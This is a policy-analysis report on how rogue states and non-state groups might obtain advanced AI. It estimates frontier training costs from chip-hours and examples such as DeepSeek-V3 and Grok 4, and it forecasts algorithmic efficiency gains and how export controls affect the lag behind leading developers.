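# The Spread of Advanced AI to Rogue States and Non-State Groups: Costs, Controls and Evasion

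## What has to be judged, and the terms needed

In this report, advanced AI means general-purpose software that can write text and computer code, answer questions in science and mathematics, and carry out tasks on a computer. Frontier models are the most capable of these systems at any given time. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build them. Software that helps a hospital secure its network can also help an attacker break into it, so governments have begun to restrict who may buy AI chips and, in some places, how developers may build and release their models.

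To judge whether a state or group can obtain advanced AI, and whether the rules of stronger states can stop it, an analyst must name the actor, the capability and a date. "Can North Korea get AI?" is too vague to answer usefully, but evidence can help answer "Could North Korea, by the end of 2027, run a model that finds software flaws as well as the best model of late 2025 did?" The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and the date a particular actor obtains it. A control that cannot keep a capability out permanently may still lengthen the lag.

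Most arguments on the subject involve two claims. The cost claim is that advanced AI is so expensive that only a few rich firms and states will have it. The evasion claim is that rules binding those firms and states will fail because others will evade them or were never subject to them. Both have serious support. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can govern AI through its chips, but they list the incentives for evasion and diversion among the limits of that approach. Diversion is the movement of a controlled good to a user or country without a licence for it.

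The two claims are in tension. If the cost claim held without exception, evasion would hardly matter, since a state that ignored every rule still could not afford the result. But the cost estimate is for a leading system built from scratch. An actor that accepts last year's level of performance, or starts from someone else's model, would have lower costs.

### How developers make a model and run it

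Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights are useless before training. During training, software feeds the network an example, measures how wrong its output is, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. What the network learns is stored in the weights, so for practical purposes they are the model. The weights are a file, and anyone who obtains it has a copy as good as the original.

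Bengio and colleagues divide AI development into stages. After collecting and cleaning the data, developers pre-train the model on material from across the internet, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model in post-training, using narrower examples and rewards for good answers. This stage needs less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour. Finally, developers combine the model with a chat window, filters and other software to make a product.

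Governments have found computing power, or compute, easiest to count. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A law in California and a draft rule in China both use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for a very large model. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of a good data-centre chip of the early 2020s, would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many. Twenty thousand such chips, running at full speed without a pause, would need about 58 days. Real clusters run below full speed and would take longer.

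The chips do the arithmetic. The data centre houses and cools them and links them so closely that they can work on one problem, and it uses a great deal of electricity during a large run. Staff decide what to train, write the software, prepare the data and keep the run from failing. They can also develop better methods, which can make up for less hardware up to a point. Sastry and colleagues point out that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, with roughly the amounts of data and compute already available to others.

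Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of advanced AI. They are physical objects that a regulator can count and a seller can refuse to hand over, and very few companies can make the best ones. By contrast, a person can share data, methods or finished models and still have them. For these reasons Sastry and colleagues consider compute an especially effective place for governments to intervene. They prescribe no particular policy, and they concede that narrow models trained with little compute might be dangerous too.

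Running a finished model, which specialists call inference, is a much smaller job than training one. Each answer takes some compute, and newer reasoning systems, which work through intermediate steps before replying, take more. The total grows with use, so serving one team takes far fewer chips than serving millions of people. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes. No single AI chip has that much memory, so one copy would need several chips working together. That is a real obstacle for an individual with a laptop, but a government or a criminal group with money could buy or rent the chips at modest expense, and would need thousands of times fewer than the training run used.

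### Three ways to have a capability

An actor can train a model, copy one, or use one that somebody else runs. These routes differ in what the actor needs and in who can later take the capability away.

Training requires everything described above, but the actor need not own the chips. It can rent chips in another country's data centre and use them over a network, which export lawyers call remote access. This differs from using someone else's model, because an actor that trains on rented chips ends up with its own weights.

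Some developers publish their models' weights for download, so copying these "open-weight" models can be lawful and free. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that anyone with enough computing power can then use them however they like, including for cyber attacks. Developers cannot undo publication. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that they address the risks before release, because they cannot revise training decisions once the weights are public, and nobody can trace the versions well once they spread. Someone who steals the weights gets the same file without the developer's consent.

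An actor that copies a model gains less than one that trains it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, points out that firms that publish weights usually keep their training data and training code private. Someone with a copy can run and adapt the model, but lacks the data and code that would help train the next one. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, falls between copying and training. It transfers behaviour without transferring weights. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning a model on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. That figure excludes the cost of pre-training the model that was fine-tuned.

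Using a model hosted by someone else is the cheapest option and the least secure. The user sends requests through a website or programming interface and never receives the weights (Shivam 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The provider can log the user's activity, refuse certain requests and close the account.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. An analyst should first ask whether the hackers used the company's online service or ran a downloaded copy. DeepSeek could immediately cut them off from its service, but nobody could cut them off from a downloaded copy, and the useful questions would then be about the next model DeepSeek publishes. Neither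 case would show that the hackers could train a model. The most common mistake in this field is to conclude that an actor cannot have a frontier model because it cannot train one. The opposite mistake, treating a group with access to a chatbot as an AI power, is nearly as common.

### Rogue states, listed states and regulated powers

After the Cold War, American officials adopted the term "rogue state" for governments they accused of supporting terrorism, threatening their neighbours or seeking weapons of mass destruction. In a 1994 *Foreign Affairs* article, Anthony Lake, then the US national security adviser, applied the idea to North Korea, Cuba, Iran, Iraq and Libya. The State Department replaced the phrase with "states of concern" in 2000, but later administrations brought back "rogue state".

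The objection to the term "rogue state" is that it describes a relationship with Washington more than a kind of conduct. Noam Chomsky and Jacques Derrida both attacked it as a cover for American power, and Chomsky has applied it to the United States itself. Turkish leaders have used it for Greece, Syria, Armenia and Israel. Because so many sides can use the term equally well, it cannot sort actors in an assessment, however real the conduct they mean by it.

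A list that anyone can look up does better. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, where the groups appear, takes D:5 from the State Department's embargo list, which prevails if the two differ. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary of a rule issued in November 2026, gives the membership at that date as 24 countries:

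- Europe: Russia and Belarus
- East, South-East and Central Asia: China, North Korea, Burma, Cambodia and Afghanistan
- Middle East: Iran, Iraq, Syria, Lebanon and Yemen
- Africa: Libya, Sudan, South Sudan, Eritrea, Somalia, Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo
- Americas: Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Haiti

The list is still one government's view, and it concerns arms sales, not AI. It includes Haiti and the Central African Republic alongside Russia and China, which have far greater means. Pakistan, which BIS places in Country Group D on other grounds, is not in D:5. But the list's membership is fixed on any given date, so two analysts who disagree about Iran can agree on whether it is included. The list also has direct legal force in this field, because the November 2026 rule on chips uses D:5, plus Macau, to define the countries whose companies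 it restricts.

Groups and individuals need separate treatment because lists of countries don't include them. A non-state actor is a firm, criminal group, armed group or person acting without a government's authority. The US Treasury keeps lists of designated terrorists, terrorist organisations and drug traffickers, but many of the people who might misuse AI will not be on any list.

The regulated powers, on the other side, are states that lead in AI or its supply chain and whose developers work under binding rules, whether strict or lenient. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into law. Some rules govern what a country's own developers may do. These don't apply to foreign groups, so a foreign group can ignore them without evading anything. Other rules govern what may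 leave the country, above all chips, and a foreign buyer has to get round those. People who make the evasion claim tend not to distinguish between the two kinds of rule.

### China on both sides

China meets the definition of a regulated power and is also on the arms-embargo list. Its AI companies work under content controls and a licensing regime, and are the main target of American chip restrictions. Katten reports that BIS aimed the November 2026 rule primarily at companies in China and other restricted countries that rent large amounts of American computing power from data centres in third countries. The chip shortage is evident in the size of Chinese training runs. ChinaTalk, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP as of October 2026, a fifth of the 10^26 mark.

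Chinese firms publish some of the strongest models that anyone can download, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has over two trillion weights. A government or group that US rules shut out of the chip market can therefore copy a model that a Chinese company, itself short of chips, has already trained.

China has started to treat the spread of advanced AI as its own problem. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or licenses. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's reason, which an American official could also have given: the risk that non-state actors or other malicious users would use the technology to attack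 critical infrastructure and government systems.

ChinaTalk reads the draft as requiring companies to get a licence to export the weights and core code of any model that reaches 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion weights or a place in the world's top ten. The Straits Times describes a narrower rule, limited to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Under either reading, the draft does not cover most online services, and it exempts technology that is already public, so it would not recall anything already released.

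The draft was not yet law in early December, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal. A temporary duty to register such exports had applied since October. Companies were already adjusting. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 before release. By contrast, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) relays a state-media account that two leading developers could continue operating abroad as usual.

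An assessment therefore has to consider China both as an actor whose own access to chips is in doubt and as a supplier whose decisions about releasing models determine much of what Iran, North Korea or a criminal group can copy.

### The steps in order

For a named actor, capability and date, the assessment runs as follows.

1. Work out what it costs to train a model with the capability.
2. Forecast how fast that cost will fall.
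3. Compare the cost with the actor's money, chips, power and staff.
4. Check whether the actor could copy or use a model instead of training one.
5. Trace whether export controls keep the necessary chips away.
6. Check whether any AI law reaches the developer.
7. Look for projects that the actor may be hiding.
8. Estimate how long the restrictions will hold.
9. Weigh whether restraint by the leading powers would help the actor catch up.

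## Working out what a frontier model costs to train

Developers seldom publish what a model cost them, so analysts usually estimate the compute that went into it and convert that into money. The arithmetic is simple, and most bad estimates come from misunderstanding which costs the result includes.

### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, use this formula:

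> training cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Chip speed is the peak, in FLOP per second, which is 9.89 × 10^14 for both Nvidia's H100 and the H800, a version with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chips achieve in training. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on H800s, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

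At 25 per cent utilisation, one chip does about 8.9 × 10^17 useful operations an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Californian law, therefore needs 112 million chip-hours, which cost $225 million at $2 each. Using the favourable ends of both ranges lowers the cost to $120 million, and using the unfavourable ends raises it to $560 million. Even with an exact FLOP count, an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

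Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that relies on rewards, needs a separate calculation because it uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. The chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at a task. Denain and Wu put utilisation at 5 to 20 per cent in the body of their article and at 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, and they do not explain the difference. At 5 per cent, each FLOP costs five times what it costs at 25 per cent.

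Reinforcement learning can still be cheap. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists its cost for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, as about $530,000, for three weeks on 512 H800 chips. That excludes what MiniMax had already paid to pre-train the model it started from.

The formula gives the cost of renting chips for one successful run. The developer must also pay for failed runs, experiments to choose the design, staff and data. The estimate also applies only if somebody else has bought the chips and is willing to rent them out.

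### The 2024 cost study

Much of what people say about training costs goes back to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses three methods to estimate the cost of frontier models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten most compute-intensive at its release.

The first method starts with the price of the hardware. Cottier and colleagues added up the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, then counted only the value that this hardware lost during the training run. They assumed that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value in a year, because newer chips do more for the same money. Then they added the cost of electricity. On this basis, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million.

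The second method multiplies chip-hours by the rental prices of cloud companies, as in the formula above. Its figures were about twice as high on average as the first method's. Cottier and colleagues think it overstates the cost for most leading developers, who own their chips or negotiate private deals.

For the third method, Cottier and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of the whole development programme, but only for four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They assumed that a programme uses between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2, and added the pay of research staff, including shares in the company. Staff came to 29–49 per cent of the total, chips and other computing hardware to 47–64 per cent, and energy to 2–6 per cent. The staff figure is the weakest of these, because they got it by counting the names on each model's list of contributors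 and guessing how much of their time those people had given. They did not include the cost of training data or data-centre buildings.

Using the hardware method, Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a frontier run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Rental prices gave 2.5 times a year, so the growth rate does not depend much on the method. The cost of an individual model is much less certain. They say their hardware-based estimates are generally accurate to within a factor of three or four. One model they could check was OPT-175B, for which Meta's training log implies a cost of $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the hardware method $0.7 million.

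"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" forecasts that the largest publicly announced training run will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, if costs keep growing at the same rate from GPT-4, released in March 2023. It concludes that only the best-funded organisations will be able to pay for frontier models.

### What is known about costs in 2025 and 2026

The highest well-documented estimate for a single training run is Epoch AI's figure of $490 million for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the costliest run in Epoch AI's database, which as of July 2026 had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year, it would have cost about eighteen times as much.

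That does not refute the forecast, because a database of estimates can include only models that someone has been able to estimate. Nobody appears to have published a compute estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers have not released the weights or training details. One of them may already have cost a billion dollars. Recent repetitions of the forecast add little evidence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the annual growth in frontier costs at between 2 and 3.5 times, citing the 2024 study, whose data end in 2023. Bengio and colleagues give a rate of 3.5 times a year since 2020 and also expect runs of over $1 billion by 2027.

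Company accounts are more recent, but they cover whole companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts spending in the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and does not publish separate figures for training and research, so these totals cannot be used to work out what any one Claude model cost to train.

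Denain and Wu have the best evidence on how much of such a budget goes into final runs. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 9.6 per cent, went on the final runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. MiniMax had spent $141 million over a year, with 22.6 per cent going on final runs, and Z.ai had spent $216 million, with 12.3 per cent going on final runs. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

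By these figures, a company's research compute costs four to ten times as much as its final runs, well above the 2.2 times that Cottier and colleagues assumed. Part of the gap arises because Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on research compute, including work with no link to a particular model. Cottier and colleagues tried to isolate one model's programme, and took their multiplier from older cases such as GPT-3 and BLOOM. Denain and Wu also measured dollars rather than FLOP, which widens the gap because experiments waste more chip time than final runs do. Still, the newer numbers come partly from audited accounts, and an analyst pricing a programme today should treat 2.2 as the low end.

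Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from others which ideas work, so it needs fewer experiments and should spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs than a leader does. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not. Excluding MiniMax's Hailuo video models, whose cost is very uncertain, lowers its share for final runs to 12.2 per cent, about the same as Z.ai's.

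*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) provides a little more evidence that familiar designs need less trial and error. In the records of Moshi, a speech model, final training runs took between 0.9 and 15.5 per cent of the compute, depending on the component and the training phase. The share was much higher for the language model, the most standard component, than for the others. But Moshi is one small project, and its records don't show how much an imitator of GPT-6 or Claude would save.

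### DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollars

In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that it said performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million. People have since quoted this figure as proof that frontier AI is cheap.

DeepSeek calculated its $5.576 million figure by adding up the chip-hours used in training and multiplying them by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million H800-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. The figure is what the run would have cost at that rent, not a sum anyone paid.

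The chip-hour figure is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimated the compute from the model's design at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and got about 2.5 million chip-hours. Its dollar figure is only $2.9 million, mainly because it priced a chip-hour at a little under $1.20.

DeepSeek said plainly that the sum excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It had tested the main design features in a previous model, DeepSeek-V2. Post-training took only 5,000 hours, partly because DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from its R1 series. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of developing R1. If the 2,048 chips cost as much as H100s, they would have come to roughly $100 million with their servers and networking.

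The usual error is to compare one developer's final run with another's whole budget. DeepSeek's $5.6 million looks nearly 900 times cheaper than OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024, but the comparison is worthless because the $5 billion paid for a year of experiments and several models. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, makes a milder version of this error by comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with $50–100 million for GPT-4 without saying what either figure covers. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues give a hardware-based cost of $40 million for the final run, $90 million for hardware over the whole programme, and $800 million for buying the cluster. Depending on which of these figures is used, DeepSeek looks anywhere from seven to more than a hundred times cheaper than OpenAI.

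A fair comparison uses the same quantity for both models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million H800-hours with 30.84 million hours on the better H100 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose performance it rates as comparable or worse. The difference is about elevenfold, a large and real saving. The next section covers how often such savings recur. DeepSeek is not the only developer to achieve one. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. At $2 an hour, that would come to $4.2 million, which is only part of what OpenAI spends.

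The same error can also lead readers to overestimate the cost of training a strong model. Anthropic spent more than $7 billion on compute in a year, but DeepSeek-V3 shows that a group without $7 billion can train a strong model.

### A worked example: Grok 4

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is a useful worked example because it gives the compute in chip-hours and already accounts for utilisation. It starts from 246 million H100-hours, a figure Epoch AI based on what xAI had said about its previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up.

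1. To rent the chips, Epoch AI assumes $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, which gives a median of $490 million.
2. To own them, the developer needs enough to finish in reasonable time. If the run lasts 100 days, an assumption made here for illustration, it needs about 102,500 chips.
3. *Beyond Release* (2025) gives a price of about $25,000 for an H100. Cottier and colleagues multiply a chip's price by 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network, which brings it to about $50,400. The cluster then costs $5.2 billion.
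4. The chips draw 700 watts each at peak, and Epoch AI doubles that, near enough, for the other equipment. The servers therefore need about 146 megawatts. In its work on large data centres, Epoch AI puts buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and land at $14 billion per gigawatt, so the site adds about $2 billion.

The total is about $7 billion before training starts, some fifteen times the rental cost. A 200-day run would need half the chips and about half the money. The server prices are consistent with ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, which gives about $450,000 for a server with eight H200s, the H100's successor. That is $56,000 a chip, compared with $52,500 before networking from the method in step 3.

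The owner still has the cluster when the run ends, so only part of the $7 billion should count as a cost of the run. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, the hardware loses about $460 million in value over those chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which adds $25–62 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is close to Epoch AI's own estimate of $490 million, which used a similar method.

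Another method gives a slightly lower estimate of about $430 million. An earlier version of Epoch AI's cost model for a data centre full of H100 servers put the full annual cost of ownership at $10.8 million per megawatt, which I applied to 146 megawatts over 100 days.

These methods agree because they all start from the same 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement is no evidence that the number is right. Epoch AI calls the uncertainty significant because xAI's public statements are often vague. If final runs took the same share of research compute at xAI as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the research compute behind Grok 4 would have cost between $2 billion and $5 billion. An actor that can rent chips and already knows the training recipe would pay $490 million to repeat the final run. An actor that no cloud company will serve would need most of the $7 billion up front,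 and someone willing to sell it 100,000 chips.

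## Forecasting how fast the cost falls

The $490 million estimate for repeating Grok 4's final training run applies to one date and one method. A developer who starts later can reach the same performance for less money by renting better chips and using better methods. Training a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

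Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use that example to examine who gains from such savings. They conclude that both small developers and the richest ones gain, so capabilities can spread without the leaders losing their lead. Their model doesn't include a rate of cost decline, so an analyst has to add one to make a forecast. Published estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

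### From dollars to performance

Pilz and colleagues split the path from money to performance into two conversions. Hardware price performance, written f_h, turns an investment of i dollars into a budget of b operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns that budget into performance p. Putting one conversion inside the other gives compute efficiency, f_c:

> b = f_h(i)
> p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

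Performance here means a directly measurable quantity, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. A capability is something a person can do with the model, such as finding a software flaw. Capabilities may appear quite suddenly as performance rises.

At $2 per chip-hour and 25 per cent utilisation, the figures used in the last section, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10^17 operations. This is the value of f_h at one date. f_h rises as chips improve, and f_a rises as researchers find better methods, so the same investment buys more performance each year. This is called the performance effect.

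The access effect follows from the performance effect. Suppose $100 million buys performance p this year and more than p next year. Since performance rises with spending, some smaller sum will buy exactly p next year, and anyone whose budget lies between that sum and $100 million will be able to afford p for the first time.

Pilz and colleagues consider three actors with fixed budgets, a large investor, a smaller company and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As compute efficiency improves, the large investor gets X first, then the company, then the individual. But by the time the company has X, the large investor has a more capable model. Heim and Pilz summarize the paper in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. They call the time between the leader's discovery and its wider reproduction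 the critical period, because governments can use it to prepare.

A little arithmetic puts a length on that period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that capability grows roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. If that holds, and everyone uses the same methods, an actor with a fixed budget trails the leader by:

> lag in years = log(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

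A follower that spends a fiftieth of what the leader spends is 2.8 years behind if costs fall fourfold a year, and 1.3 years behind if they fall twentyfold. A faster fall in costs shortens the lag but never removes it. These figures apply to an actor that trains its own model, and one that can download somebody else's may wait much less.

### What changes the leader's advantage

The formula makes three assumptions, none of them quite true: that everyone's spending stays the same, that everyone knows the same methods, and that better performance is always worth having.

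Spending is the easiest factor to correct for. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a frontier training run was growing 2.4 times a year. Suppose the leader's spending grows at that rate, the follower's stays flat, and the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year. The follower still gets each capability eventually, but the lag lengthens by about seven and a half months every year.

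Secrecy has a similar result because it holds down the follower's f_a. In 2019 OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this. Pilz and colleagues say that such advances now reach other developers mainly through leaks, staff changing jobs and independent rediscovery. Google, Amazon and Meta also design their own chips, which probably cost them less to use than they cost an outsider. So a rate of progress measured on the leaders' models may overstate progress for a group that has only what they publish. Other companies can still publish their methods, though, as DeepSeek has done.

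Performance ceilings, by contrast, favour followers. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one now has almost no practical value. Once a leader reaches such a ceiling, cheaper training no longer helps it but still helps others catch up. A 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues suggested that most AI applications were still far from any technical ceiling. Pilz and colleagues, who cite it, add that there are also practical ceilings, beyond which further improvement in a model is no longer useful. For example, a voice-controlled device that has to recognise a fixed list of commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words.

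The risk from a follower's weaker model with a dangerous capability depends on whether the leader's better model can protect people from it. In computer security it might, if defenders use the better model to find and repair flaws before attackers get to them. Protection looks less likely in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. In that case, the date on which the follower reaches the capability matters more than the size of the leader's lead.

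Some dangerous models may also have been cheap to train from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used in the same year. At the conversion rate above, that is a few hundred dollars of chip time, which a state could afford even if costs never fell.

### How fast chips and algorithms improve

Estimates of how fast hardware price performance improves are fairly close. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), citing Epoch AI, gives a rate of about 1.3 times a year. Pilz and colleagues report a doubling roughly every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 1.4 times a year. At these rates, compute becomes 2.2 to 2.8 times cheaper over three years. New number formats, which let chips calculate with less precision, have improved price performance by up to another factor of ten, but a developer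 can get that gain only once.

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019, it had fallen by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did similar work for language. They collected the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of next-word prediction and fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it trained on. They added terms that let a model with the same size and data achieve a lower error each year. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given score halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to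 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, which most people round to three. The estimate covers only pre-training.

The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues needed a longer yardstick, because AI models soon get nearly everything right on any one test. They took the scores of 179 models on 38 tests and fitted a curve in which a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. That put all the models on one scale, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then wrote capability C in terms of training compute F:

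> C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average for three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained each family at several sizes with one recipe. With k fixed at that value, b rose by about 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

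The result depends almost entirely on k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a saving of 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a saving of 20 times a year. A lower k means extra compute improves a model less, so better methods must account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it, so their range runs from no saving to 50 times a year.

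The performance effect can be estimated from the same numbers. A developer that never increased its compute would still gain about 0.3 units a year from better methods, though the range is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the central estimate, better methods alone account for more than half of that rise.

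### Catching up

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It estimates only catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each of several score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level, using data from March 2023 to September 2025. The median line shows compute falling by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement of which levels are most reliable gives a factor of 57, which the title rounds to 60.

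MIRI's figure differs from those of the earlier studies partly because it includes gains from post-training, which the 2024 study left out, and from distillation, which the 2025 study tried to exclude. Unlike the leader, a follower can distil a stronger model and already knows that the goal is reachable. When an analyst is judging whether a latecomer can reproduce a capability, these gains belong in the estimate, provided the latecomer has access to a stronger model.

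Some of the difference comes from the method. Choosing the model with the least estimated compute at each level favors models whose compute has been underestimated, which exaggerates the decline. The decline is also exaggerated when the first model to reach a level used an unusually large amount of compute. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute, but methods had not improved tenfold in that week. The estimated rates of decline for different levels range from 2 times a year to almost 30,000 times a year, and several are based on only two or three models.

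In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result, since both used a great deal of compute for their capabilities. The author reran the analysis without them. The average estimate fell from 57× to 44× a year while the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections stood, including that later models are more likely to have been tuned for the tests and that many of them reason at length before answering, which moves part of the cost from training to use. The critic still agreed that 3× a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

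DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The author predicted that a year later the least compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold reduction, and the critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a thirteenfold one. These factors are much closer together than 16 and 60. Analysts can now check both predictions, as long as the scores come from the version of the index in use in 2025.

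### Which rate to use

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of these estimates, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The MIRI estimate is a factor of 20, with an interval of 2 to 200. Neither is precise enough on its own to forecast a date.

The survey also raises a doubt about all the figures. A tenfold gain in efficiency each year would mean a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs are not very different. The survey suggests that much of the gain came from better data, including text written by other models, and that some of it exists only at large scale.

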